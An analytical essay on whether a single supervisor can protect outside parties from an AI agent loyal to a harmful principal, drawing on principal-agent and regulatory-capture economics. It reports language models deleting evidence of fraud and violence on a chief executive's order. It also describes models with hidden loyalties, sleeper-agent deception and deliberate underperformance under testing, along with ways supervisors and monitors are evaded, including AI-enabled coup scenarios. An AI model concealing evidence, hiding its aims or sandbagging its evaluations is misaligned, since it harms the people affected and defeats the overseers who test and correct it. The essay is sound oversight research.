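# Whether One Supervisor Is Enough for a Powerful AI Agent Loyal to Its Principal

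## The agent, its principal and the supervisor

An AI agent is an AI system that acts on someone's behalf and decides many of the steps for itself. It might answer a researcher's letters, run an online shop or manage a manufacturer's safety tests. Its principal is whoever it acts for, which can be a company, a government or a private individual. A supervisor observes the agent and can report on it, block it or stop it. The supervisor can be an employee, an outside organisation or a second AI system. The outside parties are everyone else the agent's actions affect, from a firm's customers to the population of a country.

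Much of the research on controlling AI agents is about whether an agent will betray its principal. But a loyal agent can also be dangerous, because it can help the company it serves cheat customers or the politician it serves seize power. The principal will not stop the agent, because the principal gains. Whether outside parties are harmed then depends on the supervisor, and the question is whether one supervisor is enough.

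A supervisor observes, reports and intervenes. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as monitoring and intervening, and they count flagging a case or passing a decision upwards as interventions. Reporting should be treated separately because not every supervisor can correct the problems they find. In one of the paper's settings, a senior radiologist audits an AI tool's readings of head scans, and she may be able to correct a wrong diagnosis herself. A supervisor without that power can only tell someone else, and the outcome then depends on what that person does. AI supervisors have the same three functions. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) describes supervisory models that evaluate other agents' outputs, flag anomalies and suspend work that crosses a threshold.

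Supervision in a wider sense starts before the agent acts. Thomas Sheridan, who studied human oversight of automated machinery, divided the job into planning the task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring, intervening, and learning for next time. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, apply his scheme to AI agents and consider monitoring the hardest of the five to keep up, because attention drifts, odd events become familiar, and checking every step uses up the time the agent was meant to save. They would move much of the effort to rules that the principal sets beforehand and to inspection afterwards. That is good advice for a principal who worries that the agent will misunderstand her, but it protects outside parties much less when she intends to harm them, since better instructions then produce more harm.

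### The ordinary principal-agent problem

Economists have studied delegation for decades as the principal-agent problem, and *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) explains how it applies to AI. The problem has three parts. The first is hidden information, as when a job candidate knows more about his own competence than the employer does. The second is hidden action, since the candidate, once hired, may work hard or not, and the employer often cannot tell which. The third is that the interests of the employer and the employee diverge, so the employee has a reason to use what the employer cannot see.

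Trouble arises only when the employee's interests diverge from the employer's and much is hidden from the employer. If nothing were hidden, the employer could check the work and refuse to pay for bad work, even if their interests diverged. An employee who shared the employer's interests would use his private knowledge for the employer's benefit, which is largely why people hire experts.

The usual remedies are incentives, monitoring and enforcement, such as performance pay, audits and dismissal. Kolt doubts that they fit AI agents well. A bonus would not motivate a system that does not care about money, and making it care would create the conflict of interest that the bonus was meant to resolve. Baum and colleagues go further and replace the premise of rival interests with misalignment and drift, meaning that an AI agent's dispositions may differ from what the principal specified, or come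 to differ, without the agent having a competing interest of its own.

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, break the task of getting an AI agent to do what its principal wants into three steps. The principal has to work out her goals, convey them to the agent, and have the agent translate them into the right actions. Any step can go wrong. In one of their examples, a man tells his phone's assistant to "call Jon" late in the evening and wakes his boss instead of his brother. If the principal and agent have the same goals, and everyone knows perfectly how goals lead to actions, the problem between the two disappears.

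### What loyalty leaves unsolved

A loyal agent, in the strict sense used here, shares its principal's interests, whatever their effect on outside parties. "Interests" need not imply an inner life, and Korinek and Balwit call a thing an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals. Loyalty removes the third ingredient, diverging interests, and with it the agent's reason to keep secrets from the principal. But a loyal agent can still blunder, and Kolt points out that harm from AI agents often comes from a lack of competence rather than a lack of motivation.

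Hidden information and hidden action are also still present, but now they affect customers rather than the principal. Customers cannot see what the company's agent knows or does. The company can, but it is on the agent's side. This changes who wants monitoring. In the ordinary case, the principal pays for monitoring because it is the one being cheated. A principal with a loyal agent loses only from the agent's blunders, so it has a reason to pay for a supervisor who catches blunders, but no selfish reason to pay for one who catches harm to others unless the law gives it one.

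Korinek and Balwit distinguish two kinds of alignment. An AI system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator (the principal), regardless of the effects on other people. It is socially aligned if its goals are consistent with the broader goals of society, counting the welfare of everybody it affects. In their clearest example, Mark builds a recommendation model to keep people engaged on a social network, and it makes political polarisation worse. If Mark never wanted this and is dismayed, direct alignment has failed, because he specified too narrow a goal. If he learns of the polarisation and carries on, the system is doing what he wants, and the failure is one of social alignment. The users suffer the same harm in both cases, but better engineering would help only in the first.

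An agent can be socially aligned and still harm someone. Korinek and Balwit give the example of two corporations in fierce competition, where one firm's better AI system takes customers from the other. The losing firm is worse off, but society permits this. Because people disagree about a great deal, Korinek and Balwit ask only that an AI system respect the rankings of outcomes on which society broadly agrees.

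People broadly agree about the following case. A manufacturer's AI agent, which handles test results and customer complaints, finds a defect in a product. Concealing the defect would raise the company's profit by 10 units and cost outside parties 30. An agent that counted everyone equally would disclose the defect because concealing it causes a net loss of 20, but an agent loyal to the company counts only the gain of 10 and conceals it. The company is content with this and the customers don't know about the defect, so only the supervisor could stop the agent.

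Legal liability can also deter the company from concealment, but only to the extent that somebody finds out. Under the American law analysed in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025), a principal can owe damages for failing to supervise an agent with reasonable care, and may also be liable for the agent's wrongs as an employer is for an employee's. Say the company expects to pay the full 30 with probability *p*. Concealment then earns it 10 − 30*p* on average, which is positive as long as *p* is below one third, and the company conceals in order to keep *p* small.

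Developers could also build the limit into the agent. Korinek and Balwit favour placing some social norms directly on AI systems, because norms on operators achieve little when the operator breaks them. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) recommends training agents to be loyal to the principal except where their actions would violate the law. An agent that followed this rule would not be loyal in the strict sense, and its supervisor would have much less to do.

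Recent evidence gives no reason to count on it. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) tested 16 language models (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) in a scenario similar to the defect example but more violent. Each model played an agent that watches employees' messages at a fictional bank. Its primary goal was the bank's profitability, and it was instructed to obey the chief executive. In the scenario, an employee writes that he has found fraud and will go to the federal authorities. The chief executive asks him to come to the basement. The employee then writes that he is stuck there and bleeding, and the chief executive orders the agent to delete everything the employee sent that day.

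Rivasseau ran the scenario ten times per model and read all 160 responses himself. Twelve of the 16 models deleted the evidence in at least half of their runs, and seven did so every time. The models deleted the evidence in 105 runs overall, and in 85 of those they first reasoned explicitly about the fraud or the violence. Four models never complied: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2. Of these, only GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the injured man every time.

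The experiment used a single scenario, which Rivasseau adjusted during exploratory runs, so these numbers don't estimate rates of misconduct in real companies. For instance, he left out an open confession of murder, which had made one of the models refuse. The prompt also told the agent that deleting messages could shield the firm from liability. The four models that refused may have recognised a test, since the scenario resembles one that Anthropic had published earlier, but Rivasseau says he cannot determine whether they did. The experiment does show that most of these models destroyed evidence of a crime in at least half of their runs when the prompt told them to protect profit and obey the chief executive, who then ordered the deletion. A company may therefore need no special skill to get an agent that will conceal a defect for it.

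### Four ways past a single supervisor

A harmful act can get past a lone supervisor in four ways. The supervisor may not see it, may see it but misjudge it, may recognise it but stay silent, or may report it and be overruled by the principal.

A supervisor can easily miss harm when the agent works fast and the harm comes in small pieces. For example, the agent can conceal a defect by leaving one test out of a summary, filing complaints under a different heading and carefully wording a reply to a customer. Baum and colleagues describe this pattern, in which many small, low-stakes actions have a joint effect that becomes clear only afterwards.

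Misjudging is a separate failure because it can happen even when the supervisor has all the facts. She reads the test results and decides that the fault is within tolerance. She may lack the engineering knowledge to decide otherwise, or there may be no agreed standard yet for calling the decision wrong. An AI supervisor may also misjudge because it rests on the same kind of model as the agent and, as *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* warns, can inherit the agent's biases.

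The company has 10 to gain, and can spend part of that to make silence worth more to the supervisor than an honest report. Fear of losing a job or sympathy with colleagues may also keep the supervisor silent, without any payment.

Even an honest report may change nothing, because monitoring, as Kolt stresses, identifies problems but does not by itself prevent them. If the report about the defect goes to the company's management, it reaches the people who gain by ignoring it. Gaube and colleagues warn that making overseers responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so creates an illusion of control. A supervisor who can halt the agent is better placed to prevent harm, but the company could still restart the agent or find another supervisor.

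The four points form a chain. Let *a* be the chance that the supervisor sees the harmful act, *b* the chance that she judges it rightly, *c* the chance that she then reports it, and *d* the chance that her report prevails. Each chance is conditional on the earlier steps, so the act gets through with probability 1 − *abcd* even if the steps are not independent. With 0.9 at every point, the act gets through about 34% of the time. Reducing that to 1% requires about 0.9975 at every point. The chance of stopping the act also can't exceed the chance at the weakest point. If the company ignores half of all reports, the harm gets through at least half the time, however observant the supervisor is.

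One supervisor is enough when the chance that a harmful act gets through by any of these four routes is acceptably low. How low is acceptable depends on what is at stake, and Gaube and colleagues likewise judge oversight by how far it reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm. At a 34% chance of getting through, each attempt to conceal the defect causes outside parties an average loss of a little over 10. If an agent makes a hundred independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. A supervisor could meet this definition by blocking everything the agent does, but nobody would keep an agent on those terms, so the supervisor must also let harmless work go ahead.

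### Real and apparent loyalty

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent is loyal, but its loyalty may be only apparent. Gabison and Xian list several behaviours of language models that can mislead a principal about their loyalty. A model may tell its evaluators what they would like to hear, induce false beliefs in them, or behave as its developers wish during training while keeping other aims. Rivasseau's agents are no evidence of real loyalty either. They followed instructions to protect the bank and obey its chief executive, so we can infer little about what they would do if the bank's interests diverged from their own dispositions.

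The difference matters for the supervisor because it changes who else wants the truth. Suppose the manufacturer's agent conceals the defect from the company as well as from customers, perhaps because its training rewarded only good sales figures. The company may face a recall over a defect it didn't know about. It would welcome a report and act on it, and would have no reason to buy the supervisor's silence. The likely failures are then the first two, not seeing and misjudging, since the agent is hiding things from everyone. If the agent is truly loyal, the company already knows about the defect or would rather not know. The main dangers are then that the supervisor stays silent or is overruled, even if it sees the defect clearly.

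A supervisor cannot count on knowing in advance which kind of agent she is supervising, because the two kinds behave alike as long as serving the company suits both. If she answers only to the company, she may protect it well against an agent that deceives it, but she does very little for customers when the agent and the company have the same goal.

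## Loyal agents and principals who misuse them

A politician who wants to seize power illegally needs soldiers to hold the streets, officials to pass on the orders and workers to keep the economy going. Each of them sees part of the plan and can refuse to help, resign or talk to a journalist. Although none of them has the title of supervisor, their freedom to refuse works as a form of multi-party oversight, in which supervisors answer to different bodies. A soldier, for example, answers to the courts and to her own conscience as well as to her commander.

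Suppose a plan fails if any one of 200 participants exposes it, and each has a 2% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the plan stays secret with probability 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%. Real accomplices don't decide independently, because leaders choose people they trust, and people go along more readily when they expect others to. Human refusal therefore fails fairly often. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) reports over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. It says coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

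If 200 copies of one AI model replaced the 200 people, they would all share the same training, so if one would carry out the order, the others probably would too. In Rivasseau's bank scenario, for instance, several of the models deleted the evidence in every run. In the extreme case where all copies behave identically, if there is a 2% chance that the model is one that refuses, the plan goes ahead 98% of the time.

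A loyal AI agent also lacks some of the weaknesses that make human accomplices risky. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, point out that it can't be offered a shorter prison sentence in exchange for testimony, that its memory may be erasable, and that it doesn't act on impulse as many human offenders do. It also lacks the fear of personal punishment that restrains officials even when their superiors are corrupt.

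One example is a prisoner whose eyesight will be permanently damaged unless he takes a medicine every day for a month. He insults a guard, and the warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine. Under American law, the prisoner can sue a human warden for violating his constitutional rights, and the state will probably pay the damages. If the warden is an AI agent, the prisoner has no one to sue, because the medical staff relied on a forged note and the state is immune. The example assumes a state with unusually strong immunity, and a human warden whose employer pays the damages isn't deterred much either. Even so, replacing the human warden with an AI agent takes away the prisoner's only remedy.

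An agent's loyalty can increase the need for outside supervision. In an organisation staffed by people, hundreds of employees may catch what an appointed supervisor misses. Once the principal has replaced those employees with loyal agents, the supervisor may be the only person left who can object.

### Seizing power without accomplices

Forethought's April 2025 report considers AI systems that surpass top human experts in areas such as weapons design, political strategy and hacking, far beyond what existed at the time. It identifies three risk factors for a coup: AI systems openly loyal to one leader, AI systems secretly loyal to someone, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems. A supervisor appointed by the leader fails against each in a different way.

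Forethought does not expect singular loyalty, its term for open loyalty to one person, by default, because there will be pressure to make military and government systems follow the law. But heads of state can use their authority over armies to press for obedience. In one of the report's scenarios, a military under pressure from a rival power trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first. A supervisor may notice an unlawful order to these robots, but if she works for the head of state, her report goes to the man who gave the order, and there are no longer any officers who might hear her warning and refuse to carry it out.

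A secretly loyal system appears to serve an institution while it works for a principal its users don't know about. Forethought thinks the most likely culprit is the head of a leading AI company. He could order the company's AI researchers to build the loyalty into the next generation of systems, which would build it into their successors, and an army could eventually buy one of them. A supervisor he appoints sees only the files he lets her see, and she may need the training data and the code to find the hidden loyalty. Her auditing tools may also come from the company and share that loyalty. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them. But in 2025 Forethought considered this deception basic and easy to discover, and thought it would be very difficult to plant in a prominent system unnoticed. It expects that to change once AI systems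 do most of the research.

If a leader has exclusive access to the best AI systems, his supervisor may see what is going on and still be unable to judge it. Looking for software flaws to repair is much like looking for flaws to attack, and if the leader's AI systems are far better than hers, she has to take his word for which he is doing. A company could also design and manufacture weapons without human workers who might tell her. If the system is also secretly loyal to the leader, it can deliberately underperform when she tests it.

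The three can build on each other. Forethought imagines a government project in 2030 whose director gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He has them plant a secret loyalty in everything the project produces, and outside testers can't find it because no other organisation's systems are as capable. The military deploys the products, and when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director's robots surround the White House.

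The report describes a chain of scenarios and calls the risk "alarmingly high" without giving a probability. The coups it describes require very capable AI and a leader willing to try, and those that rely on open or secret loyalty also require AI systems deployed in places like the army or the government. But a supervisor who depends on the leader for her job, files and tools has the same weaknesses even with the AI systems of 2025.

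Most of the proposed safeguards bring back some of the people, or at least the separate parties, that automation removes. Forethought recommends that armies buy from several independent suppliers, so that no single supplier could subvert enough systems for a coup. But suppliers that all design their weapons with the same company's AI could pass on the same hidden loyalty or security flaw, so Forethought also recommends that they use AI systems from different developers. It would also split command over autonomous weapons, so that no one person could direct enough of them to stage a coup.

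Several groups should test how models behave, and independent auditors should search the models for hidden loyalties, with access to their internal workings, the training data and ideally the code and its history. If a company refuses outsiders that much access, Forethought suggests a thorough audit by an internal team and a more limited one by outsiders. The thorough audit would then lack the independence that outside auditors are meant to provide, because the internal team depends on the company.

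Another proposal is to have AI systems alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup, which would restore something like the check that human leakers provide. Forethought also wants powerful capabilities shared beyond the leader's circle. It suggests sharing dangerous ones with trusted groups such as auditors, government AI institutes and legislators from all the major parties, because sharing them with everybody would help terrorists and hostile states.

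The report concedes that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards, but argues that some are hard to remove alone, since a government can't rewrite its supplier's terms of service by itself. It also argues that many leaders would only try to seize power if they had an easy opportunity. This second point seems right to me, since ordinary locks deter opportunistic thieves, but nobody has tested whether safeguards deter heads of state in the same way.

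### Central control of an executive branch

Even without staging a coup, a leader can also escape the check that staff provide. In the lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025), a law professor who once worked in the US Department of Justice, argues that AI could give a president complete control of the executive branch. A popular constitutional theory holds that all executive power belongs to the president personally. In practice, one person can't direct nearly three million employees, who misunderstand instructions, delay them or quietly resist. Even a diligent president has time for perhaps 20 or 30 issues.

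Rozenshtein describes how AI could remove this limit. The government would first use AI to read employees' messages. It would then train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, and use it to check whether every memo and recommendation fits his preferences. The model could supply a presidential opinion on matters he may never have thought about, such as wetlands permits or organic labels, and he would review a sample of its decisions to keep it accurate. None of this needs superhuman AI. According to Rozenshtein, the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body set up under President Trump, had already used a language model in 2025 to classify federal employees' replies to a mass email about their jobs. This supports only the first step, and the rest is his projection.

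The argument for such control is democratic. The Supreme Court has stressed that only the president and vice president are elected by the whole nation, so a civil servant who stalls the president's lawful policy is frustrating the voters. Rozenshtein thinks this is a poor argument for total control, and suggests that the friction civil servants create may be what protects Americans from tyranny. That friction slows good policies as well as bad ones. But the employees who stall a lawful policy are also the ones who would refuse an unlawful order, and training a model to predict what the president wants would not lead it to do either.

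He is less confident about remedies. An inspector general for AI might come to serve the agencies she inspects, and secrecy rules could exempt national security systems from audits. He also mentions building respect for the law into the AI systems.

### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that last idea and distinguish two kinds of loyal agent. An "AI henchman" obeys the law only when this serves its principal, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. In the product-defect example, a henchman would conceal the defect whenever the company was unlikely enough to have to pay for it. A law-following agent also works for its principal, but it refuses illegal orders and won't use illegal means to carry out legal ones.

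Human agents already work under a rule like this. American agency law requires them to obey only lawful instructions, and soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, even from the president. O'Keefe and colleagues don't expect the market to produce law-following agents on its own, because each refusal disadvantages the principal and some customers would prefer an agent that breaks the law for them. They want the law to require that agents be law-following, at least where agents exercise government power. The agents need not obey every law, but they should follow the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligence. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) add that governments should verify that an agent follows the law before giving it official power.

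The proposal puts the check inside the agent instead of adding a second supervisor. In one of the article's stories, set in 2032, a president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate her opponent. An outside supervisor would have to discover the order, recognise it as unlawful, report it and persuade somebody to act in time. A law-following team only has to recognise that the order is unlawful and refuse. It has no salary to lose, and its refusal doesn't depend on a report that somebody could overrule.

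However, an agent that handles one small step may not recognise the crime. Forethought notes that some misuse becomes apparent only over many sessions, and recommends that people review the logs afterwards. Outside parties also learn nothing from a refusal. The manufacturer whose agent won't hide the defect can try another agent, and customers won't find out unless the first agent can alert somebody. Somebody also still has to check that the agent follows the law. O'Keefe and colleagues say that current training methods often fail and offer no strong guarantee, so their proposal reduces the work of outside supervisors but doesn't replace them.

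Someone also has to interpret the law when the agent acts. If the agent relies on its own reading, it may reach eccentric conclusions and apply them in thousands of places at once. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing to have the agent predict what a court would decide, ignoring the chance that a judge might take a bribe or the president might grant a pardon. But many rules that bind the executive branch never come before a court, and the president can issue interpretations that bind the whole branch. If the agents accept those interpretations, the principal is interpreting the law that should restrain him. If they don't, the requirement to follow the law may intrude on his constitutional authority. The article leaves this question open.

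Giving judges the final say creates a different concentration of power, since one district judge's ruling might change the behaviour of every law-following agent in the country. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that such disputes go first to a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country. More generally, they reply that law at least has recognised sources and procedures for settling disagreements, which ethics lacks. This is a good reply for disputes that can wait for a court, but it doesn't help much during a coup that is over within hours.

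A law-following agent also gives no protection against a harmful law. A human official may refuse to enforce a cruel statute, or may not get round to it. Rozenshtein warns that legislators set harsh penalties on the assumption that prosecutors would ignore minor offences, and that AI could enforce the law against all of them. The problem is worst when the principal writes the law, because a leader who controls the legislature can make an order legal before he gives it. Some wrongs may not be illegal. Forethought thinks that planting a secret loyalty may be one of them, and would prohibit it separately.

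One could give agents good values instead of laws. A commenter on an early forum version of the idea, *Law Following AI 1 Sequence Introduction and Structure*, argued that an agent guided by human preferences would follow any obviously good law anyway. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that somebody must choose the values, and that this would usually be the developer. They cite the public anger in 2024 when Google's Gemini produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943. They argue that laws in a republic have a better claim to bind people who disagree, because elected bodies pass them and courts can review them. They don't say that law should be the only constraint. Their argument is persuasive while legislatures and courts are independent of the principal, but it weakens as he gains control of them.

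O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report on a meeting of more than forty scholars, where one suggestion was that an agent might owe duties to its user, the general public and even the Constitution, and balance them. Such an agent would be harder to govern, because when it refused an order, neither its principal nor a supervisor could easily tell whether it had weighed the duties properly, made a mistake or followed some aim of its own. A fixed legal limit leaves less to weigh, but someone must still decide whether the agent reads statutes by their wording or by their purpose.

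Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, identifies the central innovation of the law-following AI proposal as giving agents legal duties without making them legal persons. Workshop participants objected that judging fairly whether an agent had broken its duty might require giving it some rights, such as counsel and an appeal. The workshop proceedings accept this but maintain that agents could still have far fewer rights than most legal persons.

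### The case for undivided loyalty

These difficulties lend some support to the opposite design, an agent that does what its principal wants and leaves the law to people. Its main advantage is predictability. A supervisor can treat any departure from instructions as a fault, whereas if the agent may sometimes refuse, she has to investigate each refusal. Unwarranted refusals can also be dangerous. In an example from the workshop proceedings, an autonomous weapon wrongly declines to engage a lawful target and so endangers the soldiers who rely on it. According to Forethought, military AI systems in 2025 were designed only to follow instructions, while their human operators were responsible for legality.

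That division of labour also makes it clear that the person who gave the order is responsible for the wrong, since the agent contributes no judgement. By contrast, a principal with a law-following agent can excuse himself by saying that he took its compliance as a sign that the order was lawful. Some workshop participants similarly worried that developers might escape attention if the law treated the agent as the wrongdoer.

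O'Keefe and colleagues agree that an agent must reliably do what its principal intends before anyone can control it. They want the legal limit as well, and the principal would remain liable for the harm his agent causes. Clear responsibility deters a principal only if somebody can enforce it. Officials often have immunity or an employer who pays their damages, and a president may pardon them. A loyal agent can also destroy the evidence, or hide its lawbreaking even from the principal so that he can truthfully deny having known.

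Workshop participants disagreed about whether rules like those on employers' liability could give private companies adequate incentives. The doubters argued that insurers will bear much of the cost, and that insurance against cyberattacks doesn't seem to have improved security much. But few disputed that liability will deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials. Undivided loyalty is therefore easier to defend in an online shop's agent than in an army's. In either case, it leaves supervisors outside the agent to protect outside parties, which they can do only if the principal can't buy their silence.

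## How a supervisor's silence is bought, and what honesty costs

Some of the parts a factory worker makes are faulty. The owner can count the parts but can't tell which are faulty, so he hires an engineer to test a sample and report how many are. If he cuts the worker's pay for each faulty part she reports, the worker has a reason to be careful, but also a reason to pay her to report fewer.

The economist Jean Tirole (1985) used this example in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* to analyse three-level organisations. The owner is the principal, the engineer is the supervisor and the worker is the agent. The engineer makes nothing, and the owner employs her only because she sees things he can't. Tirole found the same structure in a defence ministry that checks a contractor for the government, and in a head waiter who watches the waiters for a restaurant's owner.

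If the engineer and the worker can't make private deals, the owner's best choice is to pay her a fixed salary. She gains nothing by lying, and he learns everything she knows. But if they can make private deals, a very small bribe is enough to make her lie, because her salary is the same whatever she reports. Changing how he pays her doesn't help in this example. She can always understate the faults, so if the pair earn more together when she reports few, she will report few and they will share the gain. If they earned more together when she reported many, the worker would have a reason to make faulty parts. The owner is therefore better off not hiring her.

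### Evidence that the supervisor can hide but not forge

In his 1986 version, Tirole assumed that the supervisor can hide evidence but can't forge it, which makes her useful again. Suppose the worker's machine is either good or bad. The worker knows which, but the owner sees only the output, which depends on both the machine and the worker's effort. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of the machine's condition and sometimes finds nothing. The worker knows what she has found and can offer her a payment. She then either shows the owner the proof or says she found nothing, and the owner pays them both according to the output and her report.

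The machine may be good or bad, and the supervisor may or may not find proof of which, so there are four cases. When she finds no proof, she has nothing to sell. When she finds proof that the machine is bad, the worker wants the owner to see it, because it explains the low output. Her silence is worth money only when she finds proof that the machine is good, because if she hides it from the owner, the worker can slack off and blame the machine.

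In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1988) applied the same reasoning to a monopoly, the agency that regulates it, and Congress. The firm knows whether its costs are high or low, and the agency sometimes finds proof. A firm with low costs can make extra profit by passing for one with high costs, so it will pay the agency to hide proof that its costs are low. To prevent this, Congress has to pay the agency more for producing the proof than for reporting that it found nothing. The difference must at least equal the value to the agency of the biggest bribe the firm would pay.

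A bribe is usually worth less to the official than it costs the firm, because both sides risk prosecution, officials would rather have cash than an expensive dinner, and doing favours for a firm may offend their sense of public service. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (2026) suggests that colleagues who check one another's work may similarly need incentives to evaluate honestly that outweigh the largest bribe on offer.

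If Congress meets the condition, nobody pays a bribe. Laffont and Tirole prove that Congress loses nothing by using only arrangements that prevent bribes, because it can pay the agency whatever the firm would have paid, and at a lower cost. Even without bribes, the threat of bribery can be costly, because Congress may have to reward the agency and adopt rules that would make no sense if everyone were honest.

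### The price of a report about the defect

In a simplified version of the manufacturer's product defect example, suppose first that the agent is disloyal and hides the defect from the company as well as from customers. The supervisor has the test results, which she can hide but not forge. The agent gains *G* = 10 from her silence and can pay her out of a budget it controls. Each unit it pays is worth *k* to her. Here *k* = 0.5, because she might get caught or have to take the bribe in a form she doesn't much want, so a bribe of 10 is worth only 5 to her.

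The supervisor's silence is worth 10 to the agent, so the agent won't pay more than that, and the most she can get is *kG* = 5. If the company pays her 6 for the report, she will report, because the agent would have to pay 12 to match it.

The reward has to exceed the following amounts for other values of *k* and *G*:

| Gain from silence (*G*) | *k* = 0.2 | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
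| 10 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| 50 | 10 | 25 | 45 |
| 200 | 40 | 100 | 180 |

Laws against bribery, audits of expenses and professional pride all lower *k*. If nobody can bribe the supervisor, *k* is zero and she needs no reward. *G* grows with the agent's power. An agent that handles the tests for one product can hide one defect. If it handles the tests for 20 products, each with a similar defect, the supervisor's silence about all of them is worth 200, and with *k* = 0.5 the reward needed to keep her honest rises from 5 to 100. Her reward has to rise with the agent's responsibilities, even if her work hasn't become harder.

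The price is still lower than the harm to outside parties if that harm exceeds the gain and *k* is at most 1. The supervisor also earns the reward only when she has proof. If one product in 20 has a defect and she finds proof in half of those cases, a reward of 6 costs an average of 0.15 per product.

The company could instead threaten to fine her for silence, but it could only impose the fine if it later found out that she had the proof. If there is a one in four chance of that, a fine of 24 works about as well as a reward of 6, provided she cares only about the average outcome. Laffont and Tirole's Congress can't use such fines, because in their model it never learns what the agency has hidden.

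Paying the supervisor for reports works here only because she can't forge them. If she could invent defects, she would collect 6 for each one. Complete test records come close to the hard evidence the model requires, but an opinion that an agent's answers look evasive does not. A principal who paid for such opinions would probably get many of them, whether or not they were justified.

The agent can also pay the supervisor in advance not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extended Tirole's model to include such deals and found that the principal can ignore them if supervision is cheap and likely to produce information.

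The defect example shows why. Suppose testing has a one in ten chance of producing proof of a defect. A reward of 6 is then worth 0.6 to the supervisor before she starts. The agent gains 1 on average if she doesn't look, so its best offer is worth 0.5 to her, and she turns it down if testing takes no effort. But if testing takes effort that she values at 0.2, she expects only 0.4 from testing and accepts. The reward would then have to exceed 7 for her to refuse.

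### When the company wants the silence too

If the agent is loyal, the company itself gains the 10, so it would pay up to 10 to prevent a report rather than 6 to get one. The supervisor then faces a coalition of the company and its agent.

Silence also becomes easier to buy when the company is the one paying. A disloyal agent has to find the money and hide the payment from the company, but the company can put a bonus through its payroll and call it performance pay, which might raise *k* to 0.9. The reward for honesty then has to exceed 9, and it has to come from somebody outside the company, such as a government.

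*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that belong to different firms. In one of its examples, several sellers on an online marketplace each use an AI agent to set prices. Each agent learns separately that rivals match price cuts and often follow price rises, so undercutting them doesn't pay. Customers pay more and every seller profits, so no seller has a selfish reason to install a control that would stop this. The paper recommends a shared agreement that makes such controls compulsory for everyone.

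Laffont and Tirole's model fits the loyal agent. The manufacturer and its AI agent together take the place of the regulated firm, the supervisor takes the place of the agency, and the outsider who pays for the truth takes the place of Congress. Laffont and Tirole developed the model as a theory of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. George Stigler argued in 1971 that an industry can acquire regulation and have it run mainly for its own benefit, whereas the older "public interest" theory treated regulators as benevolent officials who correct market failures.

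Stigler relied on Mancur Olson's theory that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little. If the harm of 30 from the defect falls on 3,000 customers, each loses 0.01, and hardly anyone will spend a day campaigning over that. The company has 10 at stake and doesn't have to organise anyone else. Laffont and Tirole added that the company buys the agency's silence. The agency knows things that Congress doesn't, and it can do the company favours by keeping them from Congress.

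Besides offering rewards, Congress can reduce *G*. In the model, it does this by weakening the firm's incentive to cut costs, moving closer to reimbursing whatever the firm spends. A firm with low costs then gains less by passing for one with high costs, so it would pay less for the supervisor's silence. But the firm also has less reason to become efficient, which leads to waste.

Similarly, if a public fund paid half the cost of every recall, disclosing the defect might cost the company 5 instead of 10, and the reward needed at *k* = 0.9 would fall from 9 to 4.5. But manufacturers would also have less reason to avoid defects.

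Laffont and Tirole show that campaigners can worsen the problem of a company's influence on its supervisor instead of offsetting it. In their example, the monopoly's production pollutes the neighbourhood. When Congress doesn't know the firm's costs, it settles for weaker incentives and lower output. A low-cost firm likes this ignorance because the firm makes extra profit. The local residents like it because lower output means less pollution, so they would pay the agency to hide proof that the firm's costs are high. Congress then has to reward the agency for revealing proof of high costs as well as proof of low costs. The firm's profit also rises when the residents are better organised.

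This last result depends on Congress being unable to shut the firm down. It also concerns residents who benefit when Congress is uninformed. Customers who want to know about a defect are in a different position, and Laffont and Tirole accept that consumer groups could improve matters by bringing in information and checking on the agency.

The model also requires someone outside the coalition who wants the truth and can pay for it. Laffont and Tirole assume that Congress seeks the general good, which they call an oversimplification because interest groups influence its members too. The assumption is reasonable enough for a manufacturer of household goods, but it fails for a head of state who uses loyal agents to seize power and already controls the legislature, because he also controls the money that would pay for a report about him.

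### Jobs, contracts and friendships

Money is the easiest bribe to model, but Laffont and Tirole consider cash bribes uncommon and think the hope of a future job with the regulated firm is more widespread. J. Ronald Fox, a former US assistant secretary of defense, observed that an officer who controls a contractor too firmly may damage his chances of a second career in the industry. The contractor doesn't have to make the officer an offer, because he can see which former colleagues it has hired.

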